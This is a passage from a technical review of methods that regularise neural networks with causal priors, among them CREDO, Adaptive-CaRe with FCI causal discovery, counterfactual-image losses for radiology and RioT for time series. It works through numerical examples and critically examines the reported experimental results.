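There is a gap between the mathematics and the loss, though. The proposition equates the slope of the effect with an *average* of gradients, while R compares the gradient with the prior at every single example. Imagine a drug with a slope of 2 for half the patients and 0 for the rest. Its average slope is 1, exactly as a prior of g(t) = t requires, and yet each patient adds 1 − ε to the loss. A network that matched a direct-effect prior everywhere, with no tolerance, would have to take the form

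f(t, Z, W) = g(t) + h(Z, W),

in which the feature cannot interact with any other. (Anyone who trusted g that far could write it into the network and train only h, with no attribution loss at all.) For a fairness rule the stricter requirement is probably what people want, since a race effect that helps some applicants and harms others is no better for averaging zero. For a drug or a house price it may well be wrong.

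### Three effects, three gradients

Priors often come from experiments, and the experiment's design determines which gradient CREDO should match. Kancheti and colleagues imagine a trial of a drug that lowers body mass index and also changes how much people exercise. If the organisers give every participant a free gym membership, everyone exercises adequately, and the trial measures the *controlled direct effect*, which is the drug's effect with exercise fixed at a chosen level. If they give memberships only to people who already exercised, the trial measures the *natural direct effect*, which is the drug's effect with exercise held at the level people would have had without the drug. If they give no memberships, exercise can change in response to the drug, and the trial measures the *total effect*.

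An invented network shows how far apart these can be. Let t be the dose, z the amount of exercise, and

f(t, z) = −t − 2z − ½tz

the predicted change in body mass index. Let exercise respond to the dose as z = 1 + t. For a patient with t = 2 and z = 3, the three gradients are as follows.

| Effect to match | What CREDO computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct | ∂f/∂t at the patient's own data | −1 − ½·3 = −2.5 |
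| Natural direct | ∂f/∂t with z reset to its value at dose zero | −1 − ½·1 = −1.5 |
| Total | ∂f/∂t + ∂f/∂z · dz/dt | −2.5 − 3 = −5.5 |

If an expert reports the total slope of −5.5 and CREDO mistakenly matches it as a controlled direct effect, training pushes ∂f/∂t from −2.5 to −5.5. This counts the effect through exercise twice, so the total slope becomes −8.5.

The controlled direct effect requires only the network and the data. The other two effects also require knowing that dose influences exercise, and by how much. Kancheti and colleagues point out that one cannot in general learn this from data, because different causal graphs can produce the same distribution. If doctors had prescribed higher doses to active people, dose and exercise might have the same correlation, but exercise would not respond to the drug and the total effect would be −2.5. So these two versions of CREDO need the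 part of the causal graph that contains the mediators (the features through which t acts) and equations for how the mediators respond. They also assume that no hidden factor influences both t and its mediators.

Matching the total effect does not determine the direct effect. A network that ignored the dose and got the whole −5.5 from exercise would satisfy the loss equally well. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which may legitimately affect income through education and job role but should have no direct effect in a fair model. They object that CREDO does not model indirect effects. The formula above does involve the mediators, but CREDO uses their equations only in the loss. The trained network still receives its inputs separately, and changing one does not change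 the others.

Their alternative builds the causal graph into the network. Extra connections among the inputs predict each feature from its causes, and a loss term penalises prediction errors. Each training epoch first updates the ordinary layers on the real inputs, then trains the whole network with predicted values replacing every feature that has causes among the inputs. The method can estimate direct and indirect effects separately, and it still works if only part of the graph is known.

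*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split for models that are already trained. It routes the path of integrated gradients along the causal graph, so that a feature also gets credit for its influence through the features it affects. The method requires the graph's arrows but not its equations, because a separate model learns from data how each feature depends on its causes. This is less than CREDO requires, and the same kind of model could supply CREDO's missing slopes dz/dt. On synthetic data with known effects, the method's feature rankings tied with those of a Shapley-based approach for the best agreement with the truth, and took a fraction of the computation.

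### Accuracy, match and noise

Kancheti and colleagues tested CREDO on twelve datasets. Four were synthetic, with known equations. The other eight were real and had no known causal graph, so only controlled direct effects could be computed for them. These are the accuracies on four of the twelve:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With CREDO |
|---|---|---|
| Grape yield (synthetic) | 82.95% | 82.60%, 82.75% or 82.10%, depending on the effect |
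| COMPAS (court records, reoffending) | 67.90% | 67.09% |
| AutoMPG (fuel consumption of cars) | 88.05% | 87.34% |
| Boston housing (house prices) | 88.2% | 85.30% |

Accuracy fell every time, though by less than one point in the first three rows. AutoMPG has only 398 cars, so if a fifth of them formed the test set, the difference would be about half a car. The drop of 2.9 points on Boston housing is harder to dismiss. The prior there was that prices rise with the number of rooms, which hardly anyone would dispute. But an extra room is probably worth more in an expensive district than in a cheap one, and a loss function that favors the same slope in both makes that difference harder to learn. This could explain part of the drop.

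In return, the effects that the networks learned moved closer to the priors. Measuring this takes some care because an effect is an average over all the other features. One can set the feature to the value α in every record and average the outputs, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced that slow calculation with an approximation around the mean input μ:

E[f | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) · C).

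Here "do" means setting the feature from outside, ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, Tr sums a matrix's diagonal, and C contains the covariances of the inputs under that intervention. In a ReLU network the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the estimate reduces to the output at the mean input and captures little about interactions between inputs.

Reddy and colleagues later measured how far several methods' estimates were from the true total effects. The table gives the average root mean squared error, where lower is better. Integrated gradients and Chattopadhyay and colleagues' average causal effect are methods for explaining a network after training.

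| Dataset | Integrated gradients | Average causal effect | CREDO | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| AutoMPG | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Lung cancer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Sachs (proteins) | 1.05 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.22 |

CREDO beats the average causal effect only on the lung cancer data. This is a weak result for a method that trains the effects directly, but the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and depends on the priors they gave CREDO. The "true" effects for AutoMPG are also less certain than the word suggests, because Reddy and colleagues drew that causal graph from domain knowledge and checked its arrows by asking GPT-3.5.

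Kancheti and colleagues also report that CREDO makes networks more robust to noisy inputs. On AutoMPG, the network trained with CREDO was less accurate than the ordinary one at a low noise level (84.80% against 86.07%) but far more accurate at a high level (79.74% against 68.35%). Between the two levels, accuracy fell by about 5 points with CREDO and nearly 18 without it.

It is tempting to credit the causal knowledge for this, but a simpler explanation is available. Small independent noise with variance σ² in every input gives the output a variance of about

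σ² Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²,

so any loss that keeps gradients small will make a network less sensitive to noise, whether or not the target is causally correct. A fair control would be an ordinary penalty on the size of the gradient. Random noise is also a different test from a distribution shift, which leaves a spurious feature perfectly legible.

### Letting the data complete the prior

CREDO's loss requires a slope, but an expert may give only a shape, such as "rising". In that case, Kancheti and colleagues assume a formula with free parameters and choose the values that give the best validation accuracy. For real data, they use the same procedure to select the function against which they score the match. The network can therefore agree closely with a "ground truth" that was partly fitted to the data.

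Suppose the network in the invented pneumonia example does not receive the intensity of care as an input. The slope for asthma that best fits the records is then −2, although asthma's direct effect is +1. If the expert correctly specifies that asthma raises risk, CREDO might search over functions g(t) = at with a > 0. Forcing the slope to be a instead of −2 adds a squared error proportional to (a + 2)², which is 9 for the true value a = 1 and 4.41 for a = 0.1. The smallest slope tried therefore has the lowest validation error, and the resulting network treats asthma as nearly harmless while matching its prior perfectly.

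The formula can fail to match the shape the expert described. For diminishing returns, Kancheti and colleagues suggest g(t) = −at³ + bt² with positive a and b. With a = 1 and b = 3, the slope is 6t − 3t², which increases until t = 1 and turns negative after t = 2. If all the data lie below 1, the network learns increasing returns. Preserving the expert's knowledge also requires restricting the parameters to a sensible range, which Kancheti and colleagues allow for.

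### When the prior is wrong

Kancheti and colleagues assume that the expert is right and leave checking the priors to future work. A wrong prior can make a model ignore a useful feature and rely on a spurious one instead. Suppose y equals x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but no effect on y, with both features scaled to variance one. An expert wrongly declares that x₁ has no effect and offers no prior for x₂. The best linear model with a zero gradient on x₁ is then f = 0.8x₂, which leaves 36% of the variance in y unexplained. Its attribution loss is zero, even though it relies entirely on x₂, which ordinary training would have ignored.

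*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) shows the same compensation in its equations for linear models. Fitting the unpenalized coefficients leaves an error that is uncorrelated with their features, so these coefficients absorb as much as possible of the effect of a correlated feature that the penalty has suppressed. A prior for one feature therefore affects the gradients of all features correlated with it, including those the expert said nothing about.

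Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, replace the expert with an estimate. Sharma was also one of CREDO's developers. Their method, AutoACER, first estimates the effect of each attribute on the label, for example the effect of the author's race on the sentiment of a tweet. It then changes that attribute in the input and penalises

(f(x) − f(x′) − estimated effect)²,

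where x′ is the changed input. This compares the effect itself and not its slope, which makes sense for attributes that switch between two values.

The estimates can be very inaccurate. In synthetic sentences with a hidden common cause, an attribute with no effect had estimated effects of 0.67 and 0.70 when it almost always agreed with that cause. Even so, Kumar and colleagues found that changing the spurious attribute altered the predictions of AutoACER's classifiers less than those of ordinarily trained ones. They also proved, for a simple linear classifier whose internal features already separate causal from spurious attributes, that only the ranking of the estimates needs to be correct, up to a constant factor.

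However, that theorem covers a loss that penalises each weight in proportion to 1/|estimated effect|. Estimates of 0.5 for a cause and 0.2 for a spurious attribute give penalties of 2 and 5, so the spurious weight shrinks more. The matching loss used in the experiments would instead pull the classifier towards an effect of 0.2 for the spurious attribute. The evidence that the matching loss is robust is therefore experimental. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) uses data only to decide which features to penalise, so it does not need to estimate effect sizes.

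### Asking for less than a slope

If all the expert knows is that an effect rises, a loss can penalise gradients with the wrong sign and leave their size alone:

max(0, −∂f/∂t).

This needs no search for a slope, and it lets the feature interact with others as long as the effect never reverses. *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (2024), which concerns models of people's choices, similarly suggests that controlling the direction of gradients may improve monotonicity more than controlling their size. *DIM* (2025) instead measures violations against a straight line fitted to the data, on features that an expert has selected, so the target again depends partly on the data.

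Like the penalty on the grey squares, sign penalties and CREDO can miss violations between the points they check. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), a penalty on a fixed grid fell to zero while the function still violated the constraint between the grid points. The paper adds a small second network as a slack variable, a classical device for turning an inequality into an equation. This was the only soft method to remove all violations in every run of the main test, but it too became less reliable in higher dimensions, where the grid is sparser. A network that was convex by construction never violated its constraint, but it fitted the data less well in every dimension tested.

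Building correct shape restrictions into a network can also help. *Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) ran simulations that estimated the average effect of a treatment, using networks with restrictions on 0 to 20 inputs. The true function obeyed these restrictions. The estimates generally varied less as more inputs were restricted, and the bias stayed small. The restrictions fixed only the direction or curvature of the response, and the networks learned the rest from the data.

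## Two medical methods: a discovered causal graph and radiologists' reasoning

CREDO needs an expert who knows how each feature affects the outcome. Two newer methods for medical data need less expert knowledge. In *Adaptive-CaRe* (February 2026), Nithya Bhasker and colleagues ran a causal discovery algorithm on patient records to decide which features a network should rely on. In *Learning Causal Alignment for Reliable Disease Diagnosis* (2025), Liu, Lee and colleagues used information that radiologists often record anyway, namely where in an image they saw something suspicious and what it looked like.

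### How FCI detects hidden causes

Adaptive-CaRe uses Fast Causal Inference (FCI), a causal discovery algorithm from 1995. Unlike many discovery algorithms, FCI does not assume causal sufficiency, which means that every common cause of the measured variables is also measured. Hospital records rarely satisfy this assumption.

FCI starts by joining every pair of variables with an edge. It then deletes the edge between any two variables that are independent, either outright or among cases that agree on certain other variables, and records which variables it held fixed. Hidden causes can leave unnecessary edges behind, so FCI runs another round of tests that also hold more distant variables fixed (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*). Finally, it infers the directions of the edges from the pattern of independences.

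*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) illustrates this with four abstract variables, which are given concrete names here. Suppose an unrecorded infection raises body temperature and causes coughing. Hot weather also raises body temperature, and dust also causes coughing. The records contain heat, temperature, cough and dust. Three edges remain after the tests: heat–temperature, temperature–cough and cough–dust.

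Heat and cough are independent. If temperature caused coughing, hot days would bring more coughing, and they don't. So temperature does not cause coughing. By the same reasoning, coughing does not cause a high temperature, because dust would then go with high temperatures. The two are nevertheless correlated, so something outside the records must cause both. FCI writes the result as

heat o→ temperature ↔ cough ←o dust.

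An arrowhead means the variable it points at does not cause the one at the other end. A circle means the data do not determine the relationship. For example, heat may cause the temperature, the two may share a hidden cause, or both may be true. Glymour and colleagues note that no algorithm based only on independences could determine which.

### From the graph to a penalty

Adaptive-CaRe turns the graph into a mask A, where Aⱼ = 1 if feature j has an edge with an arrowhead at the outcome, and Aⱼ = 0 otherwise. The mask keeps features whose edge to the outcome is →, o→ or ↔. It drops features that have no edge to the outcome, that the outcome causes, or whose edge has a circle at the outcome.

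If body temperature is the outcome, the mask keeps both heat and cough, although cough does not cause it. Bhasker and colleagues include such features deliberately, because cough stands in for the infection, which is missing from the data, and so improves the prediction. This makes the mask looser than a strict causal-graph target. They also assume that the outcome depends on the kept features in the same way everywhere, which is a strong assumption for features with a ↔ edge. For example, if the records don't name the hospital, the hospital marker on a chest X-ray and pneumonia share a hidden cause, and a correct graph could lead the mask to keep the marker. Liu and colleagues draw the typical shortcut in medical images this way, with a hidden variable that influences both the shortcut and the diagnosis.

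The mask can also drop a real cause. If an outcome has one recorded cause and one recorded consequence, the chain cause → outcome → consequence produces the same independences as the reversed chain. FCI then leaves circles at both ends of each edge, and the mask excludes both features.

The attribution loss is the average over patients of

Σⱼ |xⱼ · ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ| · (1 − Aⱼ),

which is gradient times input, summed over the features that the mask dropped. Take a patient with four measurements (1.2, −0.5, 2.0, 1.5), a network whose gradients there are (0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6), and a mask of (1, 1, 0, 0). The penalty is 2.0 · 0.5 + 1.5 · 0.6 = 1.9, and the first two features don't count however large their gradients are. A patient whose third and fourth measurements were zero would add nothing, even if the network were very sensitive to them. Whether that happens depends on where the scale has its zero,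 so a temperature in Celsius and the same one in Fahrenheit lead to different penalties.

This is close to the penalty that Ross and colleagues used on Decoy MNIST. The main differences are that an algorithm supplies the mask and that every patient has the same one. Because the mask never varies, a very large penalty weight has much the same effect as deleting the dropped features. A smaller weight lets the network use a dropped feature if doing so improves the predictions enough, which is sensible when the graph may be wrong.

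### A smaller gap, but no better test score

The synthetic data have five features. X₁ and X₂ cause the label, which is 1 with probability

σ(1.5X₁ + 1.5X₂ + 2X₁X₂),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A proxy feature represents a symptom of the disease. In the training data it is +2 for positive cases and −2 for negative ones, plus noise with variance 1. The spurious feature follows the same rule in training, but in the test data it is pure noise with variance 9. The fifth feature is noise throughout. Each of three runs had 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. The table gives median F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are 1 at best.

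| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Small neural network | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| The same with weight decay and early stopping | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression on kept features only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CASTLE, an earlier causal regulariser | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression with the Adaptive-CaRe penalty | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Small neural network with the Adaptive-CaRe penalty | 0.89 | 0.81 |

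The penalty lowered the neural network's training score from 0.99 to 0.89 and left its test score at 0.81, so the gap between the two shrank only because the training score fell. But the network beat the version with ordinary regularisation by 0.03, and its importance scores ranked the two causes above the proxy and the spurious feature. With logistic regression, the penalty gave erratic results, with test scores from 0.47 to 0.83 over the three runs.

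A short calculation shows that the sum of the proxy and the spurious feature has the right sign for 99.8% of training cases but 74% of test cases, roughly matching logistic regression's results. The proxy alone has the right sign for 97.7% of cases in both sets, so a model that used only the proxy would have outperformed every method in the table. But the proxy and the spurious feature have identical statistics in the training data, so no method that learns from those data alone could determine which would remain predictive in the test data. A mask based on a correct causal graph would drop both features.

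The label depends partly on chance, so even someone who knew the formula could get only about 80% of cases right from the two causes alone. The penalised network's training score of 0.89 therefore suggests that it either memorised some cases or still relied partly on the features it was supposed to ignore.

The table also lacks a control: a neural network trained only on the kept features, which would show whether the penalty has any effect that deleting the other features doesn't. The logistic regression on the kept features cannot represent the product X₁X₂, so its score of 0.75 is partly due to the type of model.

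The next test used ALARM, a standard model of patient monitoring with a known causal graph. Bhasker and colleagues drew 100 simulated patients from it and predicted high blood pressure, whose direct causes in the graph are cardiac output and blood vessel resistance. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the network ranked these two causes highest and had a median F1 of 0.56. With λ = 0.01, it also used easier predictors, such as heart rate and blood carbon dioxide, and its median F1 was 0.67. The network with ordinary regularisation had a median F1 of 0.70.

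Five-fold cross-validation leaves 20 patients in each test set, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.70 means little. The drop to 0.56 is large enough to take more seriously. But the training and test patients come from the same simulation, so the experiment can measure how much the penalty lowers the score but not whether it serves its purpose, which is to protect the network under distribution shift by making it rely on true causes.

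The same goes for the one test on real patients. It predicted death in hospital for 500 people from SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients, again with λ = 0.01 and five folds, so each fold had 100 test patients. Bhasker and colleagues first removed features that would give the answer away, such as the total length of stay and doctors' own survival estimates. They describe the penalised network's accuracy as competitive. They also note that the network used the disease category and the number of days a patient had already spent in hospital, which they interpret as robust proxies for how ill the patient was. That is plausible, but nobody knows the true graph for these patients, and the number of days a patient spends in hospital before entering a study could easily depend on the hospital.

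### How wrong an estimated graph can be

FCI returns the right graph if all its independence tests give the right answer, which they would with unlimited data. Glymour and colleagues point out that for finite samples there is in general no bound on the probability of error and no confidence interval for the graph.

In *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025), Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (one of FCI's inventors) call FCI correct in theory but "fragile in practice". They blame repeated testing. FCI tests a pair of variables many times, holding different sets of other variables fixed, and permanently removes the edge between them if any test finds them independent. Suppose each test detects a real but weak link 95% of the time. If 20 such tests were independent of each other, the chance of keeping the edge would be only 36%. The tests actually overlap, so the figure would differ,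 but more tests still mean more chances to lose the edge.

Small samples make each test less reliable. If a test holds three variables fixed and each has three levels, it divides ALARM's 100 patients into 27 groups averaging fewer than four patients. Bhasker and colleagues used a test based on gradient-boosted decision trees, which handles mixed data and assumes little about its distribution. Averin and colleagues list the need for large samples and slow computation among the drawbacks of tests based on machine learning.

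The mask may keep a useless feature if a test wrongly adds an edge, or drop a cause if a test wrongly removes one. Wrongly removing an edge also loses information that FCI needs to orient other edges, so one mistake can lead to others. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms*. They ran FCI on records of 1,008 people from an Alzheimer's study and compared the results with a graph of eight edges they had assembled from the medical literature. In some runs, a single test wrongly found a gene variant to be independent of the brain's glucose metabolism, so FCI produced a graph in which both directly cause the build-up of tau, a protein involved in the disease. In the reference graph, the gene variant affects tau only through another protein, amyloid beta, and glucose metabolism does not affect tau at all.

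On average across 100 resampled datasets, 24% of FCI's edges matched the reference graph, and FCI found 46% of the reference edges. Both figures include even edges whose direction FCI left open. Halving the sample changed the scores little. Quartering it to about 250 people produced more spurious edges, though that is still well over twice as many people as in the ALARM experiment.

These scores cover whole graphs. Adaptive-CaRe needs only the edges at the outcome, but those contained errors too. Even after Shen and colleagues had ruled out some impossible edges, FCI drew the edge between tau and the diagnosis in the wrong direction. A mask built from that graph would have penalised tau, one of the two strongest predictors of the diagnosis.

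It isn't clear that allowing for hidden causes is worth the trouble at realistic sample sizes. Ramsey and colleagues also tried a shortcut they named LV-Dumb, which never looks for hidden causes and cannot draw a ↔ edge. In their simulations, it was often as accurate as their most careful method.

### Counterfactual images as attributions

Discovery algorithms of this kind are of little use for images, where the variables are thousands of pixels and no single pixel causes cancer. Liu and colleagues take their target from radiologists, and they replace the gradient with a different attribution. For each training image x they search for a *counterfactual image* x*, a slightly changed version that the network assigns to the other class y*:

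x* = the x′ that minimises L_pred(f(x′), y*) + c · d(x′, x).

The distance d, with its weight c, keeps the changes few and small. The pixels that had to change are the ones that decided the classification, and the size of each change serves as the attribution. With a mask M that is 1 inside the area the radiologist marked and 0 elsewhere, the attribution loss is the average over images of

‖(x* − x) ⊙ (1 − M)‖₁,

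the total change outside the marked area. A network that one can talk out of "malignant" by erasing something in the corner of the image pays for it.

A simplified example reduces an image to two numbers, the darkness of a lesion and the darkness of a marker in the corner. The network adds them with weights 1 and 3 and calls the image malignant if the sum is positive. An image with values (1, 1) scores 4. If d is the sum of the squared changes, the smallest change that brings the score to zero lowers the lesion by 0.4 and the marker by 1.2. The loss counts only the change in the marker, so it is 1.2. If training swaps the weights to 3 and 1, the loss falls to 0.4.

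If the distance d adds up absolute changes, the smallest change that lowers the score by a given amount affects only the input with the larger weight. After the swap, the search would alter only the lesion, and the loss would be zero even though the marker still supplied a quarter of the score. A counterfactual image shows the smallest change that would change the network's decision, which need not involve everything the network relies on.

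Liu and colleagues call earlier penalties on input gradients "associational" and their own causal. That distinction seems too strong, because the gradient also measures a causal effect on the network's output, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues pointed out. Counterfactual images add larger changes, which could expose a function that is flat around every training image and steep in between. A gradient penalty misses such a function. However, Liu and colleagues propose to search for these images by gradient descent, which would not move on a perfectly flat stretch either. Their proof that x* identifies the causes of the network's decision assumes that the search always finds a unique best solution. The proof also doesn't establish what ought to cause the decision, which the radiologists have to supply.

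### Differentiating through a search

Training requires the gradient of the attribution loss with respect to the network's weights θ. This loss depends on x*, which is found by a search and has no explicit formula in terms of θ. Differentiating through every step of the search would take a lot of memory.

Liu and colleagues use the implicit function theorem instead. Let T(x, θ) be the quantity that the search minimises. At the minimum its derivative with respect to x is zero, and it has to stay zero when θ changes slightly and x* moves along. This gives

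∂x*/∂θ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²T/∂θ∂x,

where H contains the second derivatives of T with respect to x. For example, T = (x − θ)² + x² has its minimum at x* = θ/2. Its second derivative in x is 4 and its mixed derivative is −2, so the formula gives 2/4 = ½, as it should. One needs to know where the search ended, but not how it got there.

The theorem requires T to be smooth and H to be invertible. A plain sum of absolute changes is not smooth at pixels that stay the same, so the smoothness requirement conflicts somewhat with the wish for sparse changes.

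For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, H would have 100 million entries. The conjugate gradient method solves the equation without computing H. Each step needs only the product of H with a vector, which can be approximated from the difference between two gradients at neighbouring points. Every update of the network still requires running a search and then solving an equation for each image, and Liu and colleagues say the amount of computation is the training method's main limitation.

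### Attributes between image and diagnosis

Radiologists note attributes of a lesion, such as a blurred margin or spikes at its edge, and base their diagnosis on them. Liu and colleagues copy this with two networks, one that predicts six attributes from the image and another that predicts the diagnosis from the attributes. The counterfactual search runs backwards through both, first finding the smallest change to the attributes that would reverse the diagnosis, and then the smallest change to the image that would produce the changed attributes. Each step has its own attribution loss.

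The loss on attributes needs a target too, and here the annotations fall short. Radiologists recorded which attributes were present but not which ones decided the case. Liu and colleagues estimate this from the data. For a benign lesion, they compare the probability of "benign" as things stand with the probability if a certain set of attributes had been present:

score = 1 − P(benign with these attributes present) / P(benign as recorded).

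If adding spikes would lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, spikes score 0.75. A lobed shape that would lower it only to 0.6 scores 0.25. For a malignant lesion, the comparison has to set attributes to absent instead. The printed formula does not do this, so it would give every attribute already present a score of zero. The method scores all sets of up to three attributes and takes the highest-scoring set as the cause of the diagnosis.

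This requires that no attribute makes cancer less likely. Adding an attribute to a set can then never lower its score, so the highest-scoring set will usually contain three attributes, whether or not the radiologist had three reasons. Part of the "radiologists' reasoning" in this method is therefore a statistical estimate with a fixed size.

### Results on lung and breast images

The lung data, LIDC-IDRI, consist of CT images of nodules, with 731 for training, 238 for validation and 244 for testing. The breast data, CBIS-DDSM, are mammograms, with 691 masses for training and 200 for testing. Liu and colleagues added a plus or minus sign to the top left corner of every image as a spurious feature. The sign matched the diagnosis in the training images, with plus for malignant and minus for benign, but was random in the validation and test images.

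They report accuracy and the share of a heat map that falls inside the marked area. The heat map comes from class activation mapping, which shows the image regions that most strongly activate the network for a class. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Heat map in marked area (lung / breast) | Accuracy (lung / breast) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 5.7% / 14.3% | 53.5% / 59.2% |
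| With the loss on counterfactual images | 58.7% / 62.1% | 70.1% / 63.3% |
| With that loss and the attributes | 75.1% / 80.5% | 72.2% / 65.6% |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 3.4% / 8.4% | 65.6% / 55.9% |
| Network that sees only the marked area | 100% / 100% | 78.9% / 72.6% |

On the lung images, the network without additions did barely better than chance, as one would expect if it had learned to rely on the sign. Adding the loss on counterfactual images raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the lung images and by 4.1 points on the breast images. Adding the attributes raised it by about two more points, or about five patients in each test set, and part of that gain may come from the extra labels.

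The accuracy figures are better evidence than the heat maps, because a network that still relied on the sign would do badly when the sign is random. Liu and colleagues also trained with no sign at all and got accuracies of 70.7% and 65.2%, practically the same as with it, so the sign evidently no longer mattered. They give no figure for an ordinary network trained without the sign, so it is unclear whether the loss lowers accuracy when there is nothing to correct.

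On each of Liu and colleagues' three datasets, the accuracies of Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty and one other baseline add up to 100%, give or take a rounding error. They were 65.6% and 34.3% on lung nodules, 73.0% and 27.0% on brain scans, and 67.9% and 32.1% on breast ultrasound. This would happen if one network called every image benign and the other called every image malignant. A badly chosen penalty weight could be the reason, since Ross and colleagues had found that a weight that is far too large stops a network from learning anything. If this reading is correct, the penalty's poor results don't show that gradient penalties fail on medical images. They do provide a more modest benchmark for the new method, which beat the suspected constant answer by 6.6 points on lung nodules, 10.5 on brain scans and 11.8 on ultrasound.

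### Knowing where to look

Both teams planted a spurious feature that was predictive in training but failed in testing. A radiologist knows without any data that a plus sign in the corner of an image is not a symptom. FCI uses only the data, and in Bhasker and colleagues' training set a real symptom and an artefact looked the same, so it could only keep both or discard both.

A wrong edge in an estimated graph changes the mask for every patient, whereas a carelessly marked nodule affects only one of the 731 images. But someone has to mark all those images, while FCI needs only the records.

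Marks limit where the network should look, but the loss puts no restriction on what it uses inside the box, so it can still rely on an artefact that happens to lie there. The loss also treats the use of relevant signs elsewhere in the lung as an error. For the lung data, the label comes from radiologists' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how malignant a nodule seemed. The causal diagram that Liu and colleagues draw, from image to attributes to label, therefore describes how radiologists decide. A network that matches it perfectly has learned to agree with radiologists, even when they are wrong about the cancer.

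For tabular records, the two sources can be combined, and even a little prior knowledge can substantially improve the discovered graph. When Shen and colleagues restricted FCI so that neither disease markers nor other demographic facts could cause a person's age, sex, education or genes, the share of its edges that were correct rose from 24% to 42%, and the share of reference edges it found rose from 46% to 55%. The software that Bhasker and colleagues used for FCI accepts such restrictions.

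## Time series with known important time steps

Engineers can often mark which parts of a recording contain the evidence, just as radiologists can mark regions of an image. For example, someone who runs a metal press may know which part of each stroke reveals a defect and which part only reflects the speed of the machine. This knowledge is less detailed than a lagged causal graph, which also specifies which series drives which. *Right on Time* uses it to penalise attributions at misleading time steps. PhysAttNet trains attention to focus on time steps that are supposed to matter.

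### Penalising moments and frequencies

Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, brought the penalty that Ross and colleagues had used on Decoy MNIST to time series. Their method, RioT, takes a mask a with a 1 at every time step that an expert considers misleading and a 0 everywhere else. If e(x) are the attributions for a series x, the attribution loss is the average over the training series of

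Σₜ (eₜ(x) · aₜ(x))².

As in the older penalty, the unmarked steps have no target.

The attributions are integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, which is the average value in standardised data. Kraus and colleagues multiply the averaged gradient by |x| instead of x so that a negative reading does not flip the sign of its attribution. A marked step with a value of zero still adds nothing to the loss, as in Adaptive-CaRe's penalty.

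A network that forecasts W future values has W sets of attributions, so the loss needs a way to combine them. RioT averages them before squaring. If a marked step pushes one forecast up by 0.6 and another down by 0.6, the two cancel and the loss penalizes neither. Averaging also shrinks the attribution of a step that affects only one of 24 forecasts to 1/24 of its value, and its squared penalty to 1/576, so a penalty weight that suits a classifier may be far too small for a forecaster.

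Some misleading patterns, such as a constant hum, run through a whole recording, so marking every time step where they occur would leave the network nothing to use. RioT therefore treats the attributions as a time series, uses a Fourier transform to split them into waves of different frequencies, and penalises the frequencies marked as misleading, so the network can still use every time step.

This is where the use of |x| turns out to matter. (In the time domain it makes no difference to the loss, since squaring removes the sign anyway.) Suppose the input is a pure wave, sin θ, and a linear network detects it with weights that follow the same wave. Gradient times input is then

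sin² θ = ½ − ½ cos 2θ,

a constant plus a wave at *twice* the frequency. A penalty on the original frequency would be zero although the network relies on nothing else. With the absolute value, the attribution is |sin θ| · sin θ, and its largest component, with an amplitude of about 0.85, is at the original frequency. Kraus and colleagues justify the absolute value only by the sign problem, but the frequency penalty seems to depend on it.

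### Planted shortcuts and a real press

To test RioT, Kraus and colleagues planted spurious features in the training data of seven public datasets and left the validation and test data clean. For classification, they either replaced a stretch of each series with a wave specific to its class or added a faint wave to the whole series. For forecasting, they either copied the future values the network had to predict into the start of some input windows or added an impulse at regular intervals. They made the masks from the known positions or frequencies of these features, in place of an expert's masks.

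These are some of the test results, averaged over five runs. The classifier is a convolutional network, and the forecaster is TiDE, a feedforward network.

| Data and spurious feature | None in training | Ordinary training | With RioT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine faults, wave in one stretch (accuracy) | 99% | 74% | 93% |
| Machine faults, wave throughout (accuracy) | 99% | 87% | 90% |
| Sleep, wave in one stretch (accuracy) | 62% | 10% | 54% |
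| Sleep, wave throughout (accuracy) | 62% | 27% | 45% |
| Energy, copied future (squared error) | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| Energy, regular impulses (squared error) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Metal press, real speed effect (accuracy) | 95% | 66% | 82% |

The penalty helped in every row of the table, though it usually recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On machine faults, it raised the accuracy of a larger classifier built on a pretrained language model from 53% to 98%, as high as without the spurious feature. Little annotation was needed, since the convolutional network reached 88% on machine faults with the wave in one stretch when only 5% of the training series had masks.

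When the Sleep data contained both kinds of wave, penalising only one left accuracy low. Accuracy was 10% without a penalty, 24% with a penalty on the marked stretch, 4% (worse than guessing) with a penalty on the marked frequency, and 48% with both. With only one penalty, the network evidently relied on whichever shortcut was not penalised, much as a linear model shifts weight from a penalised coefficient to an unpenalised one.

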